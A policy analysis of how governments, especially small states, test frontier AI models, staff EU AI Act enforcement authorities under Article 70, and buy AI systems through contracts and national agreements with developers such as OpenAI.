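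An executive order of 2 June asked companies to voluntarily let US agencies test their most capable models for 30 days before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic found it too difficult to separate foreign users from American ones, so it cut off every customer. The suspension was temporary, but it showed that US allies could suddenly lose access to a model.

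In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to American organisations only, and ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that Britain's AISI had not been able to test it. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Later that month, the White House asked both companies to hold back new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI got its access back after 17 days, following lobbying by the British government. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* that a country relying on someone else's technology should be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

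AISI's staff and budget did not change over those 17 days, so access is a separate barrier from expertise. Access depends on the developer's government as well as the developer, which leaves every country except the United States and China in a weak position, whatever its size.

Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office has had legal powers that Britain lacks. It can demand documents and access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers help most with models that are already on the European market. It is less clear what the AI Office could do about a model that a company shares only with chosen partners, although the EU's guidelines say that even internal use counts as putting a model on the market if a service in the EU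 depends on it.

Access to a model may also not be enough to judge it. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that companies still decide what counts as safe and when to stop testing, and do not have to disclose these as decisions. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies. In November the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to a workshop on such embedded evaluations, so the method is still at an early stage.

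### Does every government need its own testers?

*Getting frontier access*, which Simon Grimm wrote the day after Germany's government announced plans for an AI security institute in June 2026, argues that European governments need such institutes. The main reason it gives is access to models, rather than test results. An institute that companies trust can also arrange for its government to use the best models, for example to find weaknesses in public computer systems. Britain provides some evidence for this, as two government pilots there used frontier models to identify more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, according to NDTV Profit.

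In April 2026, any official in the world could read AISI's assessment of Mythos within a week, but officials outside the chosen group could not use the model to repair their own systems. Running tests is only one way to get that access. Most of Anthropic's first partners were companies, which qualified because many people depend on their software. A small country without an institute might do better to ask that its telecoms operator or main software suppliers be included.

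Another argument for national testers is that published results are incomplete and may stop. AISI shares much of its research only with selected agencies and companies, and the American centre no longer publishes its assessments. A country that relies on others' tests would have to trust that others will keep publishing their results and will include what it needs to know. Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as prime minister, says that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". That is a good reason for some public body to test the models, but not necessarily for every country to repeat the work.

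One argument against a testing institute in every country is that a testing team has a fixed cost, which is highest per person in small countries. Another is that access to unreleased models is scarce. More institutes would not increase the number of these models that companies are willing to share, and might make companies more cautious.

RUSI doubts that early access is as useful as governments think. The companies admit that many of their tests are harmless stand-ins for the real danger, and results vary with the tools and skill of the person using the model. RUSI also worries that focusing too much on frontier models distracts from ordinary security, such as proper passwords and protection against fraudulent emails. This is a strong objection for a small administration with two or three security staff, because those measures help against attackers with or without AI.

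Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who admire AISI, also want it to rely less on testing before release. They suggest that it do more research on how to identify and trace AI agents, and that it help British firms become trusted evaluators. Several other institutes already use AISI's free testing software, Inspect. A country can use it to test any model that is on sale. It can go further with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because no company or foreign government can then withdraw access. RUSI reports that some of these models have come close to the most capable ones on cybersecurity benchmarks.

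The two sides disagree largely because they have different countries in mind. Germany, Japan and India have the people to staff an institute, and their governments could use the bargaining power it would bring. Grimm's proposal is plausible for them, provided they hire as AISI does. In Malta or Samoa, the same institute would employ a large share of the country's specialists and would still depend on the goodwill of companies and the US government.

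A government without an institute still needs someone who can interpret test results. AISI's work on token limits shows that, to interpret a model's reported failure on a task, the reader has to check how many tokens the model was allowed and whether its score was still rising when the test ended. The reader also has to check whether the model's safeguards were on and whether anyone was defending the simulated network. These checks take some training, but one good evaluator can make them, and should apply them to the companies' own reports too.

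Governments need no secret access to test how AI models handle local languages and uses, and an ordinary subscription is usually enough. Other countries are unlikely to do these tests for them. Suppose officials in Samoa put 300 typical questions about benefits to a chatbot in Samoan, and an experienced caseworker finds mistakes in 15 of the answers, an error rate of 5 percent. The standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 300), or about 1.3 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 2.5 and 7.5 percent. That is precise enough to decide whether the chatbot should answer claimants without supervision. The caseworker would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model, which can happen several times a year.

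## Can small countries enforce an AI law?

A small government can leave testing advanced models to others, but an EU member state has to help enforce the AI Act, however few specialists it has. The Act applies in 27 countries, from Malta with about 550,000 inhabitants to Germany with 83 million. Because they all enforce the same law, their enforcement records are easier to compare than those of Singapore and India. They still differ in wealth, with income per person in Luxembourg several times that in Bulgaria.

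The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses and sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. National authorities supervise most of these systems, while the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, cites researchers who warn that leaving so much supervision to member states could make enforcement uneven.

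### What Article 70 requires

Article 70 requires every state to name two kinds of national competent authority. A market surveillance authority checks AI systems on sale or in use. It can demand documents and data sets, ask for source code under certain conditions, and impose fines. A notifying authority approves and monitors the organisations that certify some high-risk systems before they go on sale. One body may hold both roles, and one market surveillance authority also serves as the country's single point of contact.

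The state then has to staff these authorities. The text reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Designation of national competent authorities and single points of contact* requires them to have "a sufficient number of personnel permanently available" with expertise in AI technologies, data and computing, personal data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and existing standards and legal requirements. Each state has to review these needs every year.

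States must also report to the Commission every two years on their authorities' money and staff. The first report was due on 2 August 2025. That June, the European Commission's letter *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) reminded all 27 governments to assess whether these resources were adequate. None of the reports seems to be public. The Act sets no minimum number of staff, so each state judges for itself whether it has enough, and outsiders cannot check.

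The rules for notifying authorities come closest to setting a minimum number of staff. The officials who decide whether to approve a certifier cannot be the ones who assessed it, so even the smallest state needs two competent people for a single application. It can avoid this by handing the assessment to its national accreditation body, which already checks laboratories and certifiers.

A single case can require expertise in most of the seven fields. Suppose a jobseeker in Cyprus complains that a recruitment program rejects older applicants. A lawyer first has to decide whether the program counts as high-risk, which is often unclear. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40 percent of 106 uses of AI, although the study predates the final text of the Act. An evaluator then has to get the data and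 compare rejection rates by age, much as DWP's analysts did with benefit claims. Someone else has to decide whether the authority may keep the applicants' personal details. The company will probably have its own lawyers and engineers, who can contest every step. The case would take as much work in Cyprus as in Germany.

### Seven fields and few people

Gardhouse and colleagues mention only one published staffing plan, Germany's. A draft law from September 2025 proposed about 100 full-time posts for the national authority, or 1.2 per million inhabitants, while other states were still deciding how many people to hire. The same ratio would give smaller countries the following numbers of posts.

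| Country | Population (millions) | Posts at Germany's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Malta | 0.55 | 0.7 |
| Cyprus | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Estonia | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Lithuania | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Ireland | 5.4 | 6.5 |
| Finland | 5.6 | 6.7 |

At Germany's ratio of posts to inhabitants, a country would need about 5.8 million people to have seven posts, one for each field in Article 70. Eleven of the 27 member states have fewer people than that. Malta would have two-thirds of a post, which is not enough to do the work. If it hired seven people, it would have more than ten times as many per inhabitant as Germany. The comparison is rough because the German posts also cover a help desk for companies and a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which firms try out AI systems under supervision.

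The requirement that staff be "permanently available" is harder to meet than the headcount. Suppose, as before, that a specialist stays for five years and the authority needs a year to replace one. Each post is then filled five-sixths of the time, so an authority with one person in each of the seven fields has all of them covered only 28 percent of the time, or (5/6)⁷. Two people per field would raise this to 82 percent but require 14 people.

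Four officials in multifunctional posts could divide the seven fields among themselves. With fewer people, there would be fewer departures, and the four would cover all seven fields 48 percent of the time. But most departures would leave two fields empty at once, and it is hard to find a candidate who knows, for example, both cybersecurity and discrimination law.

A rich small state can probably find enough people to enforce an AI law. If Malta had as many AI researchers and inventors per inhabitant as Finland, 14 people would be about 3 percent of them, and several of the 14 posts need lawyers or safety experts instead. Staffing an institute to test frontier models would be far harder.

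Paying specialists may be harder. Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament who helped write parts of the EU AI Act, said most member states were "almost broke" and losing technical staff to companies (Riley 2025, *EU AI Act Enforcement Hampered By Lack of Funding, Expertise*). He also doubted that governments investing heavily in AI companies would want to enforce rules against them. Both problems affect large states as much as small ones. Gardhouse and colleagues add that Brussels and the national capitals are hiring from the same small group of specialists.

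### Who has named an authority

EU member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. According to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, 13 of the 27 had announced nothing a week before the deadline, and 21 had not yet submitted an implementing law. Marcelin reports that by March 2026 the Commission's public list gave a contact point for only eight countries.

That list understated progress. In April the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* still had no entry for Malta, Finland or Denmark, although the Danish law had been in force since the deadline. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that runs a website on the Act, keeps a fuller record. In its count of 17 June 2026, nine states had named both kinds of authority, twelve had draft laws, announcements or one of the two authorities, and six had named neither. The results by population are as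 follows.

| Population | States | Both named | Partly settled | Neither named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 6 million | 12 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 to 20 million | 10 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Over 30 million | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Seven of the 12 smallest states had finished (Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Ireland, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia). Of the 15 larger states, only Hungary and Italy had, while Germany, France and the Netherlands still had only draft laws. If size made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in 50. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure suggests, because the population cutoff of 6 million was chosen after looking at the results.

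Small states may have been faster because they had less to negotiate. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* attributes the delays to disputes over which body gets which powers (as in France), slow parliaments (Luxembourg) and politics (Germany, which held an early election). Ministers in a small country can settle disputes over powers informally. The legal route also affects speed. In January 2025 the Cypriot cabinet approved a plan without an implementing law, while Germany's bill had to pass both chambers of parliament. But small states can be slow too. Estonia, which is known for its digital public services, had named neither authority by June.

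Ireland's law has since taken effect, on 31 July. Lithuania, one of the seven, has also passed a law on AI supervision, which is due to take effect on 1 December. The communications regulator is to coordinate the other bodies that supervise high-risk AI, according to tv3.lt's *Priimtas dirbtinio intelekto priežiūros įstatymas*.

*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 1 September 2026) lists 72 bodies in the 27 member states, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, and treats only Bulgaria and Iceland as undecided. This looks like much more progress than in June, but some of the entries may still be plans. The list probably omits many sector regulators, since it has only 41 market surveillance authorities for 30 countries and Ireland alone has named 15.

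### Names without staff

A government can quickly name an authority by decree, but that authority starts with the staff it already had. In September 2025, Ireland announced that it was among the few states fully ready to enforce the Act because it had named some 15 authorities (Euronews, 2025). Two months earlier, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties had surveyed a different group, the nine bodies that were to get powers under the Act to protect fundamental rights, including the Ombudsman for Children and the national human rights commission.

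Seven of the nine public bodies replied to the council. None had received extra resources or any sign that they would come soon, according to the Law Society Gazette's *More resources needed for AI regulators* (2025), and the government had told some that it did not intend to provide any. The council understood that only the data protection regulator had the necessary technical knowledge. The council campaigns for stronger regulation, and it asked a year before the powers were due to begin, so the government still had time to act. But these direct replies are better evidence than anything available for most other states.

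The data protection regulator was short of people as well. In May 2026 its representative Dale Sunderland said it needed "both staff and technical expertise", according to the Law Society Gazette's *Box-tickers will find AI Office regime ‘challenging’* (2026). The regulator already leads EU data protection cases against many large technology companies, and Sunderland called this work its top priority. One in four of the matters before its supervision team involves AI.

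By June 2026 all 27 states had named their fundamental-rights bodies, but only nine had named both competent authorities. This is probably because the Act gives the extra powers to bodies that already exist, so a government only has to send a list.

### Cyprus, Finland and Ireland

The Act lets each state decide how many authorities to have. Cyprus, Finland and Ireland have each chosen a different place to put their scarce specialists.

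| | Cyprus | Finland | Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1 million | 5.6 million | 5.4 million |
| Supervision | Communications regulator, with the data protection commissioner for its own field | Existing sector regulators | 13 to 15 existing bodies |
| Notifying authorities | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Point of contact | Communications regulator | Transport and Communications Agency | AI Office of Ireland |
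| Where the AI expertise sits | Mainly in one regulator | In each regulator | Partly in a central office |

Cyprus gave the main roles to its Commissioner of Communications, who already regulated telecoms and post. *Emerging models of national competent authorities under the EU AI Act* (Parisini and Dervishaj, 2025) explains that the data protection commissioner supervises AI in its own area. This arrangement suits a country with few specialists, because one team can handle all the cases and people know whom to call. But telecoms officials know little about medical devices or lending, so they will need help from other regulators in many cases. If the team's only evaluator leaves, supervision weakens in every sector.

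Finland split enforcement among existing regulators, including those for energy, medicines and transport, under a law in force since January 2026. An inspector at the medicines agency knows how hospitals work and what a dangerous error looks like. But every regulator now needs someone who understands AI. Finland has about 4,380 AI researchers and inventors, so it can probably supply a few to each, but a country with a tenth as many would struggle. Latvia, with under 2 million people, is nevertheless considering 12 to 14 supervisory authorities.

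Ireland also relies on existing regulators, such as the central bank for financial services. A new AI Office coordinates them, supports joint investigations and gives the other authorities "centralised access to technical expertise", according to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026).

Regulators would need fewer evaluators if they shared them. Suppose 15 regulators each need an evaluator one day in ten, at unrelated times. If each regulator hired its own, each evaluator would have no AI cases on 90 percent of days. A central office with four evaluators could meet every request on about 99 days in 100. In practice the requests would cluster, because a fault in a widely used model would affect banks, hospitals and employers together, so the office would need more than four evaluators or a rule about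 which cases come first.

This design is the most promising of the three for a country of a few million people, because sector knowledge is common there and AI expertise is scarce. Its success depends on how many evaluators the office hires. An official said in May that the office had a skeleton staff, and no later figure seems to be public.

According to Mondaq's *Ireland's New AI Enforcement Framework*, the Irish law also lets inspectors make unannounced visits, buy products and reverse-engineer them, or take them apart to find out how they work. A regulator without a competent engineer could make little use of the power to reverse-engineer products.

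Population doesn't predict which design a country picks. The eight countries that Cabas Arráiz describes as centralised range in size from Malta to Germany. Spain, with nearly 50 million people, set up a new agency. The eight include the Netherlands, although a Dutch draft law of April 2026 would divide the work among ten authorities.

### More time under the 2026 amendments

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act before its main rules had taken effect. The preamble to the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the late appointment of national authorities and late technical standards as reasons for the change. The law came into force three days after its publication on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). That was about a week before the high-risk rules were due to start.

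Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, education and credit scoring, 16 months later than planned. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028.

The extra time helps small authorities that are trying to hire. In May 2025 Zenner estimated that authorities would need at least two to three years to build the capacity to regulate, which meant until between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The new date for recruitment and credit falls in the middle of that range. Estonia, which had no authority in June 2026, would be ready in mid-2028 at the earliest on the same estimate. But some governments may use the delay to put off hiring until 2027.

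The delay also exempts more systems, because a type of high-risk system already on sale before the new date generally does not have to meet the requirements until its design changes significantly. This will reduce a small authority's caseload for years, but the people those systems assess will have less protection.

Authorities already have some rules to enforce. According to Wilson Sonsini, an American law firm, transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026. For instance, people must be able to tell when they are dealing with a chatbot, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is one. The amending law also adds a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, but it weakens the Act's duty on staff training. Organisations now only have to support their employees' knowledge of AI, not guarantee a particular level, so inspectors no longer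 have to judge whether employees know enough.

### What moves to Brussels

The amending law also makes the AI Office the only supervisor of systems built on general-purpose models if the same company or group of companies made both the model and the system, or if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The states still supervise several exceptions, including AI in regulated products, in critical infrastructure and in the courts.

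| Example | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| A chatbot sold by the company that trained its model | AI Office |
| An AI assistant built into a very large social network | AI Office |
| A recruitment tool that a local firm builds on another company's model | National authority |
| An employer's use of that tool, or of the chatbot | National authority |
| AI in a medical device | National authority |

The transfer removes a fixed cost for small authorities. Malta no longer needs staff who can examine a general chatbot used all over Europe, because a single team at the AI Office in Brussels can do it for every country. This helps only if that team, which has had trouble hiring, has enough people. The amending law tells the Commission to give the office adequate resources but doesn't set a figure.

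A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to act. It has to describe the facts, the rules at issue and its reasons for suspicion. The AI Office must say within four months whether it will take the case, and explain why if it refuses. The authority therefore still needs someone who can recognise a problem in a system it does not supervise and explain the problem well enough to persuade specialists.

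National authorities also have to help the AI Office with inspections in their territory, which could be a heavy burden for Ireland, where many large AI companies have their European offices. The AI Office may borrow experts from a national authority, but only if the authority agrees, and a country with one evaluator should probably refuse.

The AI Office can charge companies that break the rules for the full cost of their cases. The EU's general law on market surveillance lets states give their own authorities the same right. A small state would benefit from doing so, because it could then pay for outside experts in a large case without keeping them on the payroll.

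Authorities must also report their measures and the results of their risk evaluations to the Commission and the other states. If Finland's medicines agency discovers a fault in a diagnostic tool, Malta can act on the result in its own market without repeating the tests. But this could lead every small authority to wait for another to investigate first.

The work left to Cyprus or Malta is mostly local. It consists of handling complaints and overseeing employers, banks, hospitals, and public bodies that buy or build AI systems. A team of about ten could plausibly answer complaints and examine a few systems a year, with sector regulators doing part of the work, but it could not routinely inspect everything on sale. Nobody can test this estimate yet, because the rules for high-risk systems, which would produce most of the cases, do not apply until the end of 2027.

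### Countries that can still choose

Iceland and Liechtenstein may be the next countries bound by Article 70. They belong to the European Economic Area (EEA), which adopts much of the EU's market law, and they and the EU are still considering whether to add the AI Act to the EEA agreement. Liechtenstein has about 40,000 inhabitants, so if it hired one person for each of the seven fields, Germany would need about 14,500 people to have as many per inhabitant. In 2024 Liechtenstein sent its office for financial innovation and digitalisation to a meeting of the Act's advisory board, which suggests that it would also make an existing office its AI authority.

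The Cayman Islands have no such obligation, and they plan to equip their financial regulator and Ombudsman to deal with AI, so they don't need a new authority. Both bodies already have legal powers and staff who know how to handle complaints. One or two specialists can write advice on AI for them and keep it up to date, whereas a new law also needs inspectors, a complaints procedure and lawyers for appeals. A government that cannot provide these may do better without the law for now, because citizens and companies would otherwise rely on a protection that nobody enforces.

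## How does a lack of specialists change what governments buy?

A government that cannot enforce an AI law can choose not to pass one, but it will still buy software, and more and more software contains AI. In a country without an AI regulator, the purchase contract may contain the only AI rules a supplier has to follow. After workshops and meetings in eleven countries and territories, the UN Development Programme similarly found in *Small States, Big Signals* (2026) that officials often make the most important decisions about AI in procurement offices, supplier contracts and software updates.

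The most detailed evidence comes from the United States, which has more AI researchers and inventors than any other country in Stanford HAI's data. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, studied 13 AI purchases at four agencies, involving 44 contracts and agreements signed between 2018 and 2025. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), also draws on interviews at a fifth agency, the Commerce Department. Officials at all five had trouble getting help from experts such as data scientists and software engineers. GAO chose varied cases rather than typical ones, so the report shows how purchases go wrong but not how often.

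### From the need to the exit

An AI purchase has seven stages, and the lack of a specialist causes different trouble at each.

Defining the need means working out what problem the agency has and whether AI would solve it better than existing methods. If nobody at the agency does this, the seller may. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for other American agencies, bought software to track building maintenance, and the supplier added a chatbot that GSA had not asked for. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) paid for a tool that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts. It dropped the tool in January 2023, before regular use began, because the improvement over existing methods did not justify the extra cost.

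A specification turns a need into requirements that a product can pass or fail, and an untrained buyer can easily choose the wrong ones. Suppose 200 of 10,000 benefit claims are false. A program that flags nothing classifies 9,800 claims correctly, so it is 98 percent accurate but useless. A program that catches 160 of the false claims and wrongly flags 300 honest ones is only 96.6 percent accurate, but may well be worth buying. The US Defense Department first funded Maven, which finds potential military targets in images, without well-defined requirements because it wanted the system quickly. Officials then found that they could not hold suppliers to their weekly deliveries.

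A specialist judging bids decides what evidence should count and tests the competing products on the same cases. VA officials buying software to help assess benefit claims told GAO that they struggled to set good criteria because they had too little technical expertise. Maven's managers gave several suppliers small contracts and tested their products before committing to larger contracts.

Contract negotiations cover both rights and price. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a tool that assesses storm and flood damage from aerial images, but did not obtain the rights to share the results with other federal agencies or the states. The Army did better on price, refusing when a supplier wanted about $300,000 per vehicle per year for targeting software, which would have totaled more than $500 million a year.

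Testing on local data shows whether a product works where the buyer will use it. FEMA's damage model had difficulty distinguishing types of homes, and officials expected more errors in regions unlike those in its training images. American guidance recommends test data that the supplier has never seen and that resemble real use, which requires someone to collect the data and know the right answers.

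Monitoring matters because an AI product and the cases it handles can both change after the sale. GSA runs leading models through the same tests over time, partly to see whether new versions justify their often much higher prices. FEMA renewed its damage tool for a year without recording the weaknesses its staff had found. By February 2026 it had retired that tool and another that helped write disaster plans, and agencies had given up three of the 13 purchases in all.

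To leave a supplier, a government needs a usable copy of the data, the right to take it elsewhere and someone who knows what the old system did. If the government's only specialist has resigned, the supplier may understand the system better than anybody in the ministry.

The United States has plenty of specialists, so a small population did not cause these failures. The agencies had not assigned enough of their specialists to the purchases, which is a weakness of governance capacity. A very small country is less likely to have an auditor able to find and publish such mistakes.

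### What the seller knows

A supplier may sell the same product to hundreds of customers, while a small government buys one only every few years. The supplier knows where the product failed, what it costs to run and what will change in the next version. Curtis and Head argue in *Navigating AI Governance* that such knowledge gaps between developers and policymakers are a problem even for mid-sized countries like Australia.

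The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 that this imbalance can affect which products are on offer. Suppose half the fraud-detection models on the market are worth $100,000 to a ministry and the other half $20,000, and the ministry cannot tell them apart. It should pay no more than the average, $60,000. If a good model costs $70,000 to supply, its makers will not bid, leaving the ministry with the bad ones. Reputation and tests published abroad weaken this effect for well-known products. The effect is probably strongest for software that a firm adapts to one country, because nobody else has tested it.

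Governments without staff who can test AI products often rely on the supplier's own tests. For example, OpenAI offers governments a programme for schools and measures its effects on pupils with tests that it developed itself. The tests may be good, but the supplier has chosen what counts as success. A ministry can reduce this problem with little effort by choosing one or two measures of its own before the project starts.

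Governments that lack specialists can also hire consultants. In June 2026 UNDP's *RFP* (2026) invited law firms to bid for work on digital identity, online services and AI in Trinidad and Tobago. Hiring outside lawyers makes sense for a contract a country signs once in ten years. But consultants take much of what they learn with them when they leave, and some also work for suppliers.

Dependence on one supplier grows with the cost of leaving. Over the next contract, the current supplier can charge more than a rival, by up to the cost of switching, before the buyer would save money by leaving. If switching costs $600,000 and the contract lasts three years, the supplier can charge up to $200,000 a year extra. That adds 2 percent for a buyer that spends $10 million a year, but 40 percent for one that spends $500,000. Switching costs rise with the size of a system, but more slowly than its price,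 because someone has to convert the data and repeat the tests whatever the size.

### Identity systems in island states

The Maldives has 1,190 islands and cannot run a government service counter on each, so it depends heavily on digital services. Shareef's *The real test of AI governance isn't in Brussels* draws on experience as the government's chief information officer and later as a minister of state responsible for technology. Biometric identity systems, which recognise people by their faces, fingerprints or irises, are among the hardest AI purchases to reverse. A small state buying one may find only two credible suppliers, and its contract is too small to matter to either. Its data may already be stored in a foreign cloud that the government cannot leave without interrupting services.

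According to Shareef, data protection authorities in these countries have between one and five technical staff. Every small state would like a system that is easy to use, costs less than half a million dollars, has algorithms the state can fully audit, and has no capacity for surveillance. No supplier can provide one, and officials know this before they draft the tender. Shareef gives no figures from a particular purchase, so the claim about two suppliers is an expert's judgment.

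Some technical questions are easy to miss. To stop people from registering twice, a biometric system compares each new person with everybody already enrolled, which takes about N²/2 comparisons for N people. A country of 500,000 needs 125 billion, so a system that wrongly matches one pair in a million would produce 125,000 false matches, even though that error rate sounds excellent. At one in a billion it would produce 125, which a small office could check by hand. A country of 5 million would have 12,500 at that same rate. A small country therefore has fewer false matches to check, but this helps only if someone in the ministry knows to ask for the error rate per comparison and how many false matches it implies.

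Open-source software gives a government more choice because anybody may read and reuse the code. Another firm can take over the system, and outsiders can inspect it. SafeDPI's *Trinidad and Tobago* describes the country's plans to use such software, including MOSIP, a platform for national identity systems. A government still needs engineers to run an open-source system, and for an identity system it usually has to buy the biometric matching software separately.

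### Contracts before laws in Trinidad and Tobago

Trinidad and Tobago has about 1.5 million people and a Ministry of Public Administration and Artificial Intelligence. In workshops with UNDP, participants from the country identified procurement as a way to govern AI before any regulation exists. UNDP explained in September 2026 that officials would put their expectations into contracts and ask suppliers harder questions before signing. A contract clause binds the supplier from the day it signs, without waiting for parliament to pass a law and inspectors to enforce it.

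This is a sensible approach for a small administration, but it covers less than a law would. A contract binds only the company that signed it, so it does not cover the AI that banks and employers use. A citizen harmed by the system usually cannot enforce the contract either.

Trinidad and Tobago's government began buying AI tools before finishing its national AI framework, which was still in development in September. Trinidad and Tobago Newsday's *Trinidad and Tobago partners with OpenAI for education programme* (2026) reported in January that the government would bring in ChatGPT Edu, a version for schools and universities. In May, after a pilot with about 550 public officers, two ministries agreed to introduce ChatGPT and the writing tool Grammarly in the administration and in education. *Ministry Of Public Administration And Artifical Intelligence, And Ministry Of Education Partner* (2026),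 a report by the broadcaster TTT, gives no price or contract terms. Several institutions share oversight of AI in the country.

Writing assistants are a fairly safe place to start, because a public officer reads the text before using it and can go back to an ordinary word processor. The order of events would matter much more for a system that decides who receives a benefit. UNDP is the government's partner in this work, so it is not an independent judge of it, and no clause from the work seems to be public yet. Stricter purchasing rules could also backfire, since UNDP (2026) lists rigid procurement among the barriers that slow digital projects in small island states even when they could buy a suitable product.

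### National agreements with AI developers

Since 2025, several governments have made agreements with AI developers that cover a whole population or school system. Four of these agreements show how differently small and mid-sized countries bargain.

| | United Arab Emirates | Estonia | Malta | Trinidad and Tobago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 10.9 million | 1.4 million | 550,000 | 1.5 million |
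| What the agreement covers | Large data centre; nationwide access to ChatGPT | ChatGPT and Google's Gemini for upper secondary schools | A year of ChatGPT Plus for residents who finish a course | ChatGPT and Grammarly for officials and schools |
| Who led or signed | G42, an Emirati AI firm | Education ministry | Deputy prime minister | Ministry of Public Administration and AI |
| Public terms | Size, builder and operators of the data centre | Limits on the use and storage of student data | Who qualifies and for how long | Products |

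None of the four governments appears to have published the price.

The Emirates' agreement of May 2025 was the first in a programme that, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, helps governments build their own AI capability in coordination with the US government. The country's national security adviser, a brother of the president, controls the lead company, G42 (IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025)). G42 builds the data centre, which has a planned capacity of 1 gigawatt, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it (EnterpriseAM). The Decoder reports that the Trump administration let the Emirates import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year. In return, the Emirates agreed to help build equivalent infrastructure in the United States.

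The Emirates offered money and a site for a huge data centre, and negotiated partly with Washington instead of OpenAI. Few countries of 11 million people can do that, and no country of half a million can. Even so, the public did not get a clear account of what the Emirates had obtained. IEEE ComSoc reported that an enhanced ChatGPT would be free nationwide, but the Jerusalem Post's *UAE signs partnership with OpenAI for nationwide ChatGPT access* reports OpenAI's clarification that the deal provides access, not free personal subscriptions.

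Estonia had far less money to offer, but it had people who knew what they wanted. The Innovator's *Estonia's AI Leap* reports that the education ministry looked for a European chatbot and negotiated with the French company Mistral, but its product was not ready. The ministry then signed with both OpenAI and Google, which makes it easier to drop either one. Neither company may train its models on student data, and both must store it in agreed data centres.

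Researchers at the University of Tartu worked with OpenAI to make the chatbot ask pupils questions instead of giving them answers. The foundation that runs the programme is funded half by the state and half by private sources, and has its own development team. It is pressing the companies to adapt their safety features so that a pupil in distress sees Estonia's emergency number, 112, instead of the American 911. By March 2026 the programme covered about 20,000 students and 4,900 teachers, according to Thian's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*.

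Estonia also offered OpenAI publicity, because its government was the first to introduce ChatGPT Edu. A small country can use that advantage only once. OpenAI has since listed Greece, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia and Trinidad and Tobago among the participants in its schools programme, and each new country brings the company less publicity.

Even Estonia has few people to check the result. The University of Tartu helped to adapt the chatbot and is studying its effects on pupils, but it also bought ChatGPT under a separate one-year agreement that ends on 5 December 2026 (University of Tartu's *ChatGPT Education*). The researchers may well be impartial, but an evaluator from another country would make the findings more convincing.

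Malta's agreement with OpenAI became public in May 2026. *Sovereign by subscription* (Emerging Europe, 2026) reports that the deputy prime minister signed it in Silicon Valley and that about 574,000 residents are eligible. Government of Malta (2026) describes Microsoft's Copilot as part of the same offer, so Malta too has more than one supplier. At the list price of $20 a month, a year of ChatGPT Plus for every eligible resident would cost over $130 million. By early November, only about 32,000 people had finished the course. Their subscriptions would cost about $7.7 million at that price, though the government may be paying much less, or a fixed fee.

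The terms are secret. Darren Carabott, an opposition member of parliament, asked the government to publish the agreement, but the economy minister refused in November 2026 because it contains commercially sensitive information (Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva*). Carabott could read the document only in confidence.

Contract secrecy harms a small country more than a large one. A government with few specialists depends on academics, lawyers and journalists to notice bad terms, and they cannot comment on a contract they have not seen. Secrecy also prevents small governments from comparing prices, while OpenAI knows what each of them agreed to. In July Malta set up a council to oversee AI in its public administration (The Malta Independent's *Government establishes Artificial Intelligence Governance Council* (2026)).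 A council like this could review future agreements before a minister signs them.

Chatham House suggests that countries can offer AI companies public data, energy or preferential treatment in return for access. Public data is the riskiest of these to offer without specialists, because a government may not know what its health or school records are worth, or how hard they are to withdraw once a company has trained a model on them.

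### Clauses, certificates, joint purchases and waiting

Model clauses spare each ministry from drafting its own contract. Shareef proposes five requirements that could serve this purpose:

- The system keeps records that nobody can secretly alter, and citizens can see how it used their data.
- Every automated decision comes with an explanation, and a human reviewer can overturn it.
- The supplier announces in advance any change to the model that affects who qualifies for a service, and tests the change for fairness.
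- Citizens' data stays in the country, and a third party keeps a copy of the model that it releases under agreed conditions, for example if the supplier goes bankrupt.
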